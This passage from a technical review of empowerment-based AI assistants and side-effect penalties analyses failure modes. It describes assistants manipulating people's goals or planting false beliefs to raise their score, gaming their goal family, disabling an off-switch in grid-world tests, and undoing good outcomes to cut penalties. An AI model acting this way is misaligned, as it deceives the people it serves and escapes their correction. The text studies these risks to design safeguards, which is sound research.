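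A model that overestimates the person has the same effect. With 19 options, individual power is 2.40 bits at β = 3, but an assistant that believed β to be 5 would compute 3.92. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, which gives the assistant a good reason to keep people rested and informed, but also a reason to prefer situations in which it merely overestimates them. They warn that errors in training the world model or in choosing the goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate versions of both and lead to "wishful thinking". Because some actions will only seem to empower people, they recommend that the assistant maximise its objective only softly, sometimes taking actions with lower scores. They also call for independent attempts to break the approach.

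The assistant might also raise its score by changing what the person wants. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* points out that people's goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that it is very hard to draw a principled line between advising people and manipulating them. A fixed goal family with equal weights offers some protection, because the assistant scores each goal as if the person had it, so persuading them to want something else does not raise the score. Weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them removes that protection. If only bread is attainable and the person is equally likely to want any of four suppers, the weighted sum is 0.25, or −2 bits. If the assistant expects that it could talk them into wanting bread 97 per cent of the time, the score rises to −0.04 bits, although no other supper has become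 attainable.

Even with equal weights, the assistant may have a reason to deceive. Heitzig and Potham say it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped them coordinate and so attain more goals. They suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant's model predicts.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that an assistant maximising individual power can game the choice of its goal family. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural change that would repair it, but the manuscript does not seem to be public yet. The obvious precaution is to fix the family in advance and prevent the assistant from changing it. But a fixed family can't include goals that people form later, so someone other than the assistant would have to revise it periodically.

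Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check that uses records of what happened. It needs two numbers: the share of occasions on which people attained the goal they were pursuing, P, and the average number of goals that each occasion satisfied, whether anyone intended them or not, K. With N equally likely goals, goal revelation is at least

P log₂ [P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)]

If there are eight possible suppers, each evening satisfies one goal, and people get the supper they want on 90 per cent of evenings, the formula gives 2.25 bits out of a possible 3. It also gives 0.19 bits if people never get the supper they want, so anyone reading the result has to check that P is above K/N, the rate expected by chance. The formula is meant only for monitoring, because training an assistant to raise the number would corrupt the measurement. It also depends on a correct record of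 what people were trying to do, and it covers only goals in the family.

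## How have penalties for side effects handled horizon and features?

An assistant that is rewarded for options has a reason to produce more of them, by stockpiling or by counting them differently. A more modest approach gives the assistant an ordinary task and subtracts a penalty from its score when its actions take options away. Researchers developed the main versions between 2018 and 2020 to prevent *side effects*, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody thought to forbid it.

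Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d is how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a moderate β, a robot crossing a room walks around a vase, because the detour loses little reward. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large and there is no other way to get it, whereas a strict ban on irreversible actions would rule this out.

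### Delay and permanent loss

The deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose builds on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, γᵣ is a discount factor, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum runs over the agent's policies. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and the term is zero. When γᵣ is exactly 1, R becomes the highest probability of ever getting to y, however long it takes.

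*Relative reachability* compares the current state with the baseline, one possible destination s at a time, and averages the losses over all the states in the world:

d = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose the assistant moves the flour to the cellar, so that bread is six steps away instead of one. Without discounting, the reachability of bread is 1 before and after, so the assistant receives no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, reachability falls from 0.99 to 0.94, and with a factor of 0.9 it falls from 0.9 to 0.53. If the assistant instead made bread impossible, the loss would be 1, 0.99 and 0.9 respectively. The undiscounted form therefore penalises only permanent loss, and gives no penalty for taking away an option that the person gets back after ten years. The discounted form also penalises delay, and at 0.9 the penalty for a five-step delay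 is about two-fifths of the penalty for losing bread forever.

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each vase broken. A room with two vases has four possible states. Breaking one vase makes two of them unreachable, for an undiscounted penalty of 1/2, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 3/4.

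The penalty levels off quickly, though. By the same calculation, breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. A logarithmic score such as empowerment would fall by one bit for each broken vase.

Comparing states one by one also detects swaps. Krakovna and colleagues note that swapping a dish of sushi for a vase could leave an agent's empowerment unchanged, because one set of outcomes would replace another. A penalty on lost empowerment would therefore miss the destruction of the sushi, which relative reachability detects.

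### Credit for something similar

In a large world the agent can seldom get back to exactly the same state, since a few crumbs will always lie somewhere else. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a version that gives partial credit for getting close:

R(x; y) = max Σ (1 − γᵣ)γᵣᵗ E[e^(−δ(sₜ, y))]

Here sₜ is the agent's state after t steps, and δ is a designer-supplied distance between states. The credit is 1 for a state at distance zero from the target and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. If all distinct states are infinitely far apart, the formula gives the same values as the original.

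The designer determines which features count by choosing the distance δ. Suppose the assistant breaks an old blue bowl and could buy another, ignoring the time this takes. If δ depends only on how much a bowl holds, the new bowl is at distance zero and the loss is zero. If δ also reflects the pattern, the distance might be 0.5, which gives a credit of 0.61 and a loss of 0.39. If δ reflects that the old bowl belonged to the person's grandmother, no purchase can reduce the distance, and the loss is close to 1.

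A distance of zero puts two states in the same group, as a feature map does, but both states still count separately in the average. Suppose there are a hundred states with bread, which differ only in how the tins stand on the shelf, and one state with soup. Even if the hundred are at distance zero from each other, losing bread lowers a hundred terms in the average, while losing soup lowers one. The designer has to correct this with weights. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback.

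### What to compare with

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. This works if nothing else changes, but people and natural processes also cause irreversible changes. In one small grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can no longer be reached, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

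Penalizing differences from a world in which the agent never did anything removes that incentive but creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt. The vase is broken in the comparison world, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty while the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

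The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that one step. The agent then receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later.

This can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it breaks in the comparison world too. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by simulating both worlds forward with the agent idle and comparing them at every later step, with later differences discounted. The penalty then has one discount factor for how long it takes to reach a state and another for how long an action's consequences take to appear. If the second is too low, a designer could still overlook damage that emerges late, even with the first set to 1.

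Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in several grid worlds. In the sushi world, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability scored close to 1 in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third world where the agent could push a box into a corner. However, for each penalty the researchers picked the β that did best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences, and a designer who had such a measure would hardly need the penalty.

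Doing nothing can also cause harm. In a car on a winding road, it leads to a crash. An agent that compares the effects of its actions with that crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that baselines in this literature are used to measure impact, not to set a standard of good performance.

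### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals. Each goal i is a reward function, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted total of that reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up the changes:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

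The agent's reward is then

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s)

where scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, do nothing), so that the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter. The method's name is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP.

The auxiliary goals serve as features. If they all concern the pantry, the assistant can throw away the family photographs without penalty, as long as this does not affect the pantry. Under certain conditions, using one goal for each state gives a penalty close to relative reachability. Turner and colleagues mostly used random goals, which assign every state an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1. Such goals require no knowledge of what people want, but they depend on the list of states, so the state representation still determines which side effects can be penalized.

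AUP also differs from relative reachability in penalizing gains as well as losses. If a person is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch lets the agent attain more than it otherwise could, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. A penalty on any change does, but Krakovna and colleagues object that it also discourages changes everyone would welcome.

Delayed effects also matter when an agent can disable its off-switch. In one example, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the goal is almost as attainable as before. Comparing disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step gives a penalty of 1. If the agent instead compares disabling it with doing nothing until shutdown, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 when the discount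 factor γ is 0.996. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues therefore had the agent predict what would happen if it took an action and then did nothing until the ninth step.

They used five small grid worlds:

- *Options*: reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner for good.
- *Damage*: reach a goal without bumping into a person who is pacing up and down.
- *Correction*: leave an off-switch alone, even though the agent will be shut down before it reaches its goal.
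- *Offset*: save a vase from a conveyor belt and do not put it back.
- *Interference*: reach a goal without stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise baseline) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, discounted) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
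| AUP with one-step comparison only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP that penalises only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, so the table does not show that auxiliary goals are better features than states.

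Whether relative reachability fails in Offset depends on the discount factor. In the comparison world the vase is already broken. An agent that has saved the vase would need a few steps to break it, so with discounting the broken-vase states count as slightly harder to reach. The agent receives a small penalty at every step until it puts the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues found that without discounting, their agent left the vase safe, because a state a few steps away then counts as fully reachable. With the stepwise baseline, the agent passed with or without discounting.

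### Varying the discount factor and the goals

Turner and colleagues also varied the settings of the one-step version of AUP. At low discount factors, the agent received a large penalty just for moving, because the auxiliary values depended on its immediate surroundings. In the crate world, the best factor was about 0.996, which gives an effective horizon of 250 steps, even though episodes lasted at most 20. Performance fell at factors closer to 1 because the auxiliary values took longer to learn.

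*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) contains a result that helps to explain the penalty for moving. If the agent can get between two states in at most k steps each way, the best value it can achieve for any auxiliary goal differs between them by at most 1 − γᵏ of the largest possible difference, where γ is the discount factor. For a change that takes five steps to undo, this limit is 97 per cent when γ is 0.5, 41 per cent at 0.9 and 2 per cent at 0.996. With a short horizon, the penalty for moving a chair can therefore be almost as large as the penalty for burning it, while with a long horizon the penalty falls mainly on changes the agent can't undo.

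In the crate world, five random goals were enough. The researchers argue that if the goals had been unrelated, it would have taken an enormous number for one to resemble "don't wedge the crate". They conclude that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. This is plausible in a world with one crate and a few corridors, where a wedged crate gets in the way of almost everything. The result is weaker evidence about a home, where someone can destroy a diary without affecting anything else.

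The weight λ also had to be limited, because the agent never finished its task at any λ above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the full penalty applied and the net reward was 1 − λ.

### A learned feature in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, in which an agent moves through a large grid of cells that live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. It noted that both penalties needed more research before they could work in such worlds. With billions of states, comparing every pair is infeasible, and random rewards for each state would take far too long to learn.

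In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues let the agent learn a feature instead:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learns to compress each view of the grid into a single number, from which another network tries to reconstruct the view.
2. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learns how much of it is attainable.
3. The agent trains on its task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty whenever an action changes the attainable amount.

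The tasks rewarded the agent for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, and the side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed them. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | slightly higher | 28% |
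| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

It is surprising that a penalty based on a one-number encoding protected the green patterns at all, since nobody had told the agent that they mattered. Larger encodings usually led to more side effects, as did using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one. The researchers' data suggest that richer goals were harder to learn, which would make the penalty less accurate. If so, the best feature in these tests was the one the agent could learn well, whether or not it reflected what people value.

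The result has several limitations. In some of the tests, the agent learned its task faster with the penalty, so the penalty may also have acted as a hint about the task. The agent's success varied across the randomly generated grids, and the researchers evaluated it on the same grids it had trained on. A crude penalty for every cell that differed from the start produced fewer side effects in two of the tasks, but also less reward. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with that crude penalty usually got no reward. The researchers varied the size of the encoding, the number of goals and the penalty weight, but kept the discount factor at 0.97, so these experiments do not show how the horizon and the learned feature interact.

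### Work since 2020

The idea has since spread to other designs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, cites relative reachability as a forerunner of its work on irreversible actions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises an action for the rate at which it harms people compared with a reference action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only harmful changes, and penalising only harmful changes failed the Correction test in the 2019 experiments.

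*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scores from other evaluators and adjusts the penalty weight according to how often things go wrong. These scores need not include an explicit discount factor, so each evaluator implicitly sets its own horizon.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to an assistant that can't observe the whole state. The penalty is based on the difference between the auxiliary scores the assistant expects after an action and those it would expect if nothing had changed. It ranks fourth of five objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. The scores describe the state itself rather than what can be reached from it, so the designer has to build any look-ahead into them, for example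 with a score for whether the off-switch would work if someone pressed it.

Nayebi proves a bound on the probability that such an assistant violates its safety objectives over many steps, but the bound's conditions require a very short horizon. Each safety margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the objectives' weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible value. The margin for the low-impact objective can't exceed that objective's own weight, which is less than a quarter of B because three others weigh more. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, an effective horizon of little more than one step. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this also raises B, so γ must still be below 1/9.

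### What a penalty avoids and what it gives up

The three kitchen plans show how a penalty differs from maximisation. Suppose that if the assistant did nothing, the person would have 8 outcomes at every step, or 3 bits, and that smaller sets of outcomes always lie within larger ones. For comparison with the earlier scores, the penalty here is the discounted average of the bits lost compared with doing nothing. Serve loses no bits, Spend down loses 2 bits at each step from step 5 on, and Stockpile loses 3 bits at each of the first four steps. If w = γ⁴, the penalties are 0, 2w and 3(1 − w), so Serve has the lowest penalty at every discount factor between 0 and 1. The assistant gets no credit for the 64 outcomes at the end of Stockpile, so it no longer has a reason to hoard for them.

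But doing nothing also has a penalty of 0. Serve doubles the person's outcomes from step 5 on, and the assistant gets no credit for this unless the repairs are part of its task. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, as AUP does, Serve has a penalty of w bits and an assistant that does nothing scores better. The person gets help only with what the designer put into the task reward.

In return, the assistant has less reason to meddle. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent maximising its empowerment would avoid irreversible damage but would also try to stop other people from doing irreversible things, such as eating the sushi. Because AUP penalises gains, it also gives the agent a reason not to increase its own POWER.

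Heitzig and Potham object, however, that both methods measure what the agent itself can attain. Suppose a tall robot puts all the flour on a shelf that the person can't reach. The person can no longer bake, but the robot can get the flour as easily as before, so neither method penalizes it much. If the robot gives away a heavy tool that only it can lift, it incurs the full penalty, even though the person may never notice the loss. To protect the person's options, the penalty would have to measure changes in what the person can attain, as individual power does.

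## How can the horizon be set so that neither the present nor the far future dominates?

If the assistant does get credit for improving the kitchen, and its score is a plain discounted average of bits, it picks Serve only at effective horizons between about 3.4 and 8.3 steps. A designer who doesn't know how long a plan's effects take to arrive could easily choose a horizon outside this narrow range. Heitzig and Potham's method of adding up power over time makes the range much wider.

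### Giving weight to the worst periods

Their measure of *long-term power* is

L(s₀) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)))^ρ]

The sum runs over the current state s₀ and the states that follow it, and E averages over chance. P is people's power in a state. With several people, it gives the most weight to those with the least power. With one person, it is that person's power in bits, when one further parameter has its simplest setting. The discount factor γᵣ determines how much the assistant values later power. The parameter η (eta) determines how much uneven power over time lowers the score, and ρ (rho) determines how much uncertainty about the course of events lowers it.

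Individual power already includes γₕ, the separate discount factor for how soon the person attains goals, so γₕ does not appear again in the formula. If γₕ is 0.99 and ζ is 2, a bakery that takes a year to open adds less than a thousandth of a goal to the person's power today, and raising γᵣ does not change that.

When η and ρ are both 1 and the world is deterministic, 2^(−bits) equals 1 divided by the number of outcomes, so the assistant prefers the plan with the lowest discounted average of 1/outcomes. This ranks plans by the harmonic mean of their numbers of outcomes, whereas the plain average of bits ranks them by the geometric mean. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest values. For example, a driver who covers half of a route at 10 kilometres an hour and the other half at 90 averages only 18. A few days without any choice therefore lower a plan's score a great deal, and plenty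 of choice later does little to raise it.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive the way of adding up over time from eight axioms. These are the ones that do most to fix its form:

- If two futures have equal power at some step, that step has no effect on which future ranks higher.
- Putting the same step in front of two futures does not change their ranking. This forces the discount factor to be the same for every step.
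- Moving greater power to an earlier step raises the score, so the discount factor must be below 1.
- Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor never changes the ranking. This leaves only bits themselves, or an exponential function of them, as the quantity to add up.

According to the paper, three forms remain: a plain discounted sum of bits, a form that rewards uneven power over time, and the form above, which discourages it. The paper adopts the last so that the assistant will even out power over time. But another of its axioms already seems to rule out the other two. This axiom requires that adding a final state in which everyone has unlimited power leaves the score unchanged, and such a state would make a plain sum of bits infinite. Anyone who thinks a wonderful last day should raise the score has to reject this axiom, which makes the plain sum possible again.

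Under the same axiom, every extra step adds a positive number to the sum and so lowers L, even if people have plenty of options at that step. Two days with 8 outcomes each get a lower score than one such day after which the model ends. An assistant could therefore raise its score by reaching an end state early, unless the designer makes end states repeat forever so that all futures are equally long.

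The axioms do not determine the values of γᵣ, η and ρ. A practical reason to choose ρ = 1 is that only then can the assistant compute the score one step at a time. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* requires η > 1 because of a case with two people. In one future, both have 1 bit today and 2 bits tomorrow. In the other, one person has 1 bit and the other has 2, and they swap tomorrow. Without discounting, an assistant with η = 1 is indifferent between these futures, while any higher value makes it prefer the swap, which keeps total power steadier.

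Heitzig and Potham also describe an alternative that sums each person's power across their lifetime before combining these totals across people. The designer could then give each person a separate discount factor based on their life expectancy.

### The three plans with η = 1

The table shows the kitchen plans' scores with η = 1. Each score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the discounted average of 1/(number of outcomes), so a plan that offered 3 bits at every step would score 3.

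| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Serve | Spend down | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.05 | 3.48 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.94 | 1.05 | 4.20 |

With w for γᵣ⁴, the averages behind these scores are:

- Serve: (1 − w)/8 + w/16
- Spend down: (1 − w)/16 + w/2
- Stockpile: (1 − w) + w/64

Serve has the lowest average when w is between 1/8 and about 0.949, which corresponds to discount factors from about 0.595 to 0.987, or effective horizons from about 2.5 to 77 steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the plain average of bits favoured Stockpile, but here it comes last because the four steps without a choice carry about a third of the weight.

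The wider range also helps when the designer doesn't know how slow the kitchen is. If the early phase lasts forty steps instead of four, the assistant picks Serve at factors between about 0.949 and 0.9987. Any factor from 0.949 to 0.987 therefore works in both kitchens, whereas no single factor did with the plain average.

| η | Discount factors at which Serve wins | Effective horizons (steps) |
|---|---|---|
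| Plain average (η close to 0) | 0.707 to 0.880 | 3.4 to 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.656 to 0.957 | 2.9 to 23 |
| 1 | 0.595 to 0.987 | 2.5 to 77 |
| 2 | 0.462 to 0.9991 | 1.9 to about 1,080 |

Aversion to periods without options therefore makes the choice of plan much less sensitive to the horizon. As η grows, the choice comes to depend almost entirely on each plan's worst step, and Serve's worst step is better than those of the other two plans.

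This does not fix bad features, though. If the features record only money, the assistant still stockpiles it, but starts at a factor of about 0.84 instead of 0.64. In the switchboard example, the person can flip switches at every step, so the count never drops and η has no effect, even though the doors stay locked.

### What the aversion costs

Suppose that fitting a new oven would close the kitchen for one day, leaving the person with no choice, but would let them make N dishes instead of 8 every day after that. With η = 1, the closed day adds 7/8 to the sum, because 1 replaces 1/8. Each later day subtracts at most 1/8, however large N is. The later days together have γᵣ/(1 − γᵣ) times the weight of the closed day, so this ratio must be more than 7 for the oven to be worthwhile. The assistant therefore refuses the oven at any discount factor γᵣ up to 0.875.

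If a person has k outcomes, the assistant will give them all up for one step to gain more later only if its effective horizon is longer than k steps. With the plain average, a discount factor of 0.8 is enough to justify closing the kitchen for a day to get an oven that raises the number of dishes from 8 to 14. Most people would accept one closed day for a much better kitchen, so the assistant's aversion to losing every option, even briefly, leads to the wrong decision.

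The assistant is more willing to accept a sacrifice that prevents a loss. Closing the kitchen for a day to prevent a fault that would leave only one dish forever is worthwhile at any effective horizon above two steps. A partial closure also adds little to the sum: going from 8 outcomes to 4 for a day adds only 1/8. If the number of dishes then rises to 64, the assistant accepts the partial closure at horizons above about 2.1 steps. It therefore has a reason to do the work in stages and keep part of the kitchen open.

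The aversion also stops the series of investments that could keep the pantry locked indefinitely. At a factor of 0.99, a rise from 64 outcomes to 76 was enough to justify four more locked steps under the plain average. With η = 1, no increase is large enough to justify them unless the effective horizon is longer than about 254 steps. Each successful investment raises this threshold, so at any fixed discount factor the assistant eventually opens the pantry.

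### Waiting for a second order

An assistant also has to decide how long to wait before it carries out an order that may be a mistake. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants either A or B and makes an error with probability ε at each step. The assistant commits in advance to act once the person has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times in a row. If they fail to confirm, they start again. In each round, the person is right every time with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ and wrong every time with probability εᵏ, and otherwise a new round begins. Adding up all possible rounds gives the person's capability of getting what they want:

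C = γₕᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γₕᵏ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ])

The table uses a goal discount of 0.99 and an error rate of 10 per cent.

| Matching orders required (k) | Capability | Chance that the assistant does the wrong thing | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.02% | 6.1 |

The assistant waits for two matching orders, so it asks for confirmation once. (The earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* says it asks twice at the same discount and error rate, but the formula gives one request.) This result doesn't depend much on the horizon, since two orders remain the best choice at any γₕ between about 0.936 and 0.993. Below that range the assistant obeys immediately.

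A higher error rate justifies more checking only up to a point. At γₕ = 0.99, the best number of matching orders to require is one at an error rate of 1 per cent and three at 30 per cent, but one again at 50 per cent, because the person then so often fails to confirm a correct order. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant maximising ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, since ordinary empowerment does not account for human mistakes.

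The example sets γᵣ to 0, so the assistant considers only the person's present power. If it also valued later power and the order was irreversible, it would have another reason to wait, because the person could no longer change their mind once it acted. Committing to a fixed k would then prevent the assistant from asking again each time the person confirms.

### Choosing less than the maximum

The soft maximisation that Heitzig and Potham recommend, because some actions only seem to empower people, can also serve as a hedge when the designer isn't sure about the horizon or the features. The assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to

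2^(βᵣQ)

where Q is the long-term power expected after that action and βᵣ sets how strongly the assistant favours the best one, as β does in the Boltzmann model of a person's choices.

Suppose each kitchen plan is a single action, η is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, which is just high enough to make Stockpile the best plan.

| βᵣ | Serve | Spend down | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 6% | 51% |
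| 5 | 29% | under 0.01% | 71% |
| Infinite | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the horizon is slightly too long, softening gives the assistant a fair chance of picking Serve anyway. Softening helps much less when the features are wrong, because the scores then often differ by a lot. In the switchboard example with three steps, the switches score 5.3 bits more than the doors. If an assistant used those scores as Q, the odds of it choosing the switches would be about 39 to 1 at βᵣ = 1, and about 95 million to 1 at βᵣ = 5.

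Softening can also make a short horizon more dangerous. Suppose an action has no effect for 50 steps and then reduces a person's 3 bits to 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it lowers long-term power by only 0.05 bits. If the only alternative is harmless, a strict maximiser would still avoid the action, but an assistant with βᵣ = 5 would take it 46 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham argue that their rule also discourages disempowerment in the far future, because delays do not change the odds between actions. This is true when a delay reduces every capability in the same proportion, but not when only the distant future gets worse.

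Small probabilities also add up over many steps. If an action would remove all 3 bits at once and for good, an assistant with βᵣ = 5 takes it only once in about 33,000 opportunities, but the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 steps is about 26 per cent. If the designer splits one bad action into a thousand slightly different ones in the action description, the assistant also becomes up to a thousand times more likely to take one of them. Softening is therefore a better hedge for choices the assistant can undo than for irreversible ones.

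### Power as a limit instead of a goal

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a constraint. The assistant would pursue another aim, such as helping its current user with what they seem to want, but could take only actions that do not lower people's power in the long run. With one person and η = 1, an action is permissible if the discounted average of 1/outcomes after the action is no higher than the current value of 1/outcomes.

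If the person currently has 8 outcomes, the limit is 1/8. Serve stays within this limit at every discount factor, Spend down only at factors up to about 0.615, and Stockpile only at factors of about 0.971 or more. Serve is therefore the only one of the three plans that the assistant may choose for effective horizons between about 2.6 and 34 steps. At longer horizons the assistant may also stockpile, but only its other aim can give it a reason to. Doing nothing is also permissible, as it is with a side-effect penalty, so the assistant's reason to help must come from that other aim too.

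The constraint can be impossible to meet. If the food in the pantry is going off, the person will have fewer options tomorrow whatever the assistant does. No action is then permissible, including the one that would save the most food. The same happens when people use up their own options, for example by spending their savings on a wedding. A designer could compare each action with doing nothing instead of with the present, but would then face the same baseline problems as side-effect penalties.

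### Learned values now, options later

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposes that the AI learn what people value in the near term and maximise their empowerment for the long term. Steven Byrnes disputes this proposal in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies.

Cannell's reason is that long-term plans for many different goals rely on the same means. Someone who hopes to write novels in twenty years and someone who hopes to breed horses both have reason to stay healthy, save money and learn new skills. He claims that maximising people's power now is equivalent to maximising their ability to achieve whatever they value later, if enough time passes before they use that power. The equivalence doesn't hold in the near term, when a novelist and a horse breeder need different things, but he thinks near-term values are much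 easier to learn.

"Equivalent" is a stronger claim than the theorems described earlier support. Turner and colleagues show which choices are better under most reassignments of rewards, and Ji and colleagues' guarantee for empowerment applies only when the rewards favour no direction. Neither result shows that having as many options as possible best serves a given person's long-term goals.

Byrnes objects that power is only a means to the things people value for themselves, such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that maximises people's power would prefer that they not "cash in" that power for these things, or even want to. Cannell imagines that the AI first makes people powerful and that they then spend their power as they like. Byrnes replies that the AI would foresee the spending and could prevent it, for instance by changing people so that they desire power for its own sake. In his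 example, replacing friendship with a system of automated contracts that coordinates people better than trust does might give them more power, but he would still consider it a bad outcome.

Cannell suggests that an AI could maximise people's empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048, so that its objective would not depend on how they spent it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this removes the specific problem he raised. Cannell would replace the single date with a continuous schedule, with a learned discount rate and learned near-term values. He would also have the AI use a conservative model of humanity that keeps it from changing people too much.

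A fixed date brings back the problem that scoring a single step never favours Serve, and events after the date matter only as far as the counting horizon extends. A rolling schedule avoids this, but the assistant then never reaches the date when it stops caring how people use their options.

Suppose the person wants to use most of the pantry for a dinner with friends. An option count gives the pantry the same score the next day whether the friends ate the food or it spoiled, so only the learned values can give the assistant a reason to help. If the dinner is worth 5 points under these values and removes 1 bit of the person's later choice, the assistant helps only if the designer has made a bit worth less than 5 points. The designer therefore has to decide how much enjoyment a bit of choice is worth, as well as where the near term ends.

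This works reasonably well for enjoyment, which mostly comes soon after the choice that leads to it, but less well for relationships. A friendship can matter to someone for forty years, but beyond the near term the assistant would value it only for the options it provides, such as help with moving house. This is the substitution Byrnes objects to. A conservative model of humanity might stop the assistant from removing people's desire for friendship, but that protection would come from the added model, not from empowerment.

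Learning people's discount rates could cause problems too. Many people would take a small treat today over a larger one tomorrow, but would choose the larger one if both were delayed by a year. No constant discount factor fits both choices, so a schedule learned from such people would violate the axiom that putting the same step in front of two futures leaves their ranking unchanged. The assistant would also copy their impatience. If it learned a factor of 0.5, it would choose Spend down even with η = 1.

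The division has one clear advantage over relying on learned values alone, because if the assistant misjudges what someone wants this week, the options it has preserved give them a chance to correct the mistake later. That protection is weakest for things that can't wait, such as time with a dying parent. In those cases the person depends entirely on the assistant having learned the right near-term values.

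## What have experiments with assistants shown?

Researchers have trained assistants to increase a person's options in grid worlds, two video games and a code editor. Du and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2020, and two of the three later studies reuse or adapt its block-moving task.

### Moving blocks for someone who is stuck

In that task, a simulated person tries to walk to a goal cell, but blocks that are too heavy for them stand in the way. The assistant sees the blocks and the person but not the goal, and it can move a block to any free cell next to that block. To score a state, the assistant samples 1,000 sequences of moves, counts the different final arrangements of the person and the blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count.

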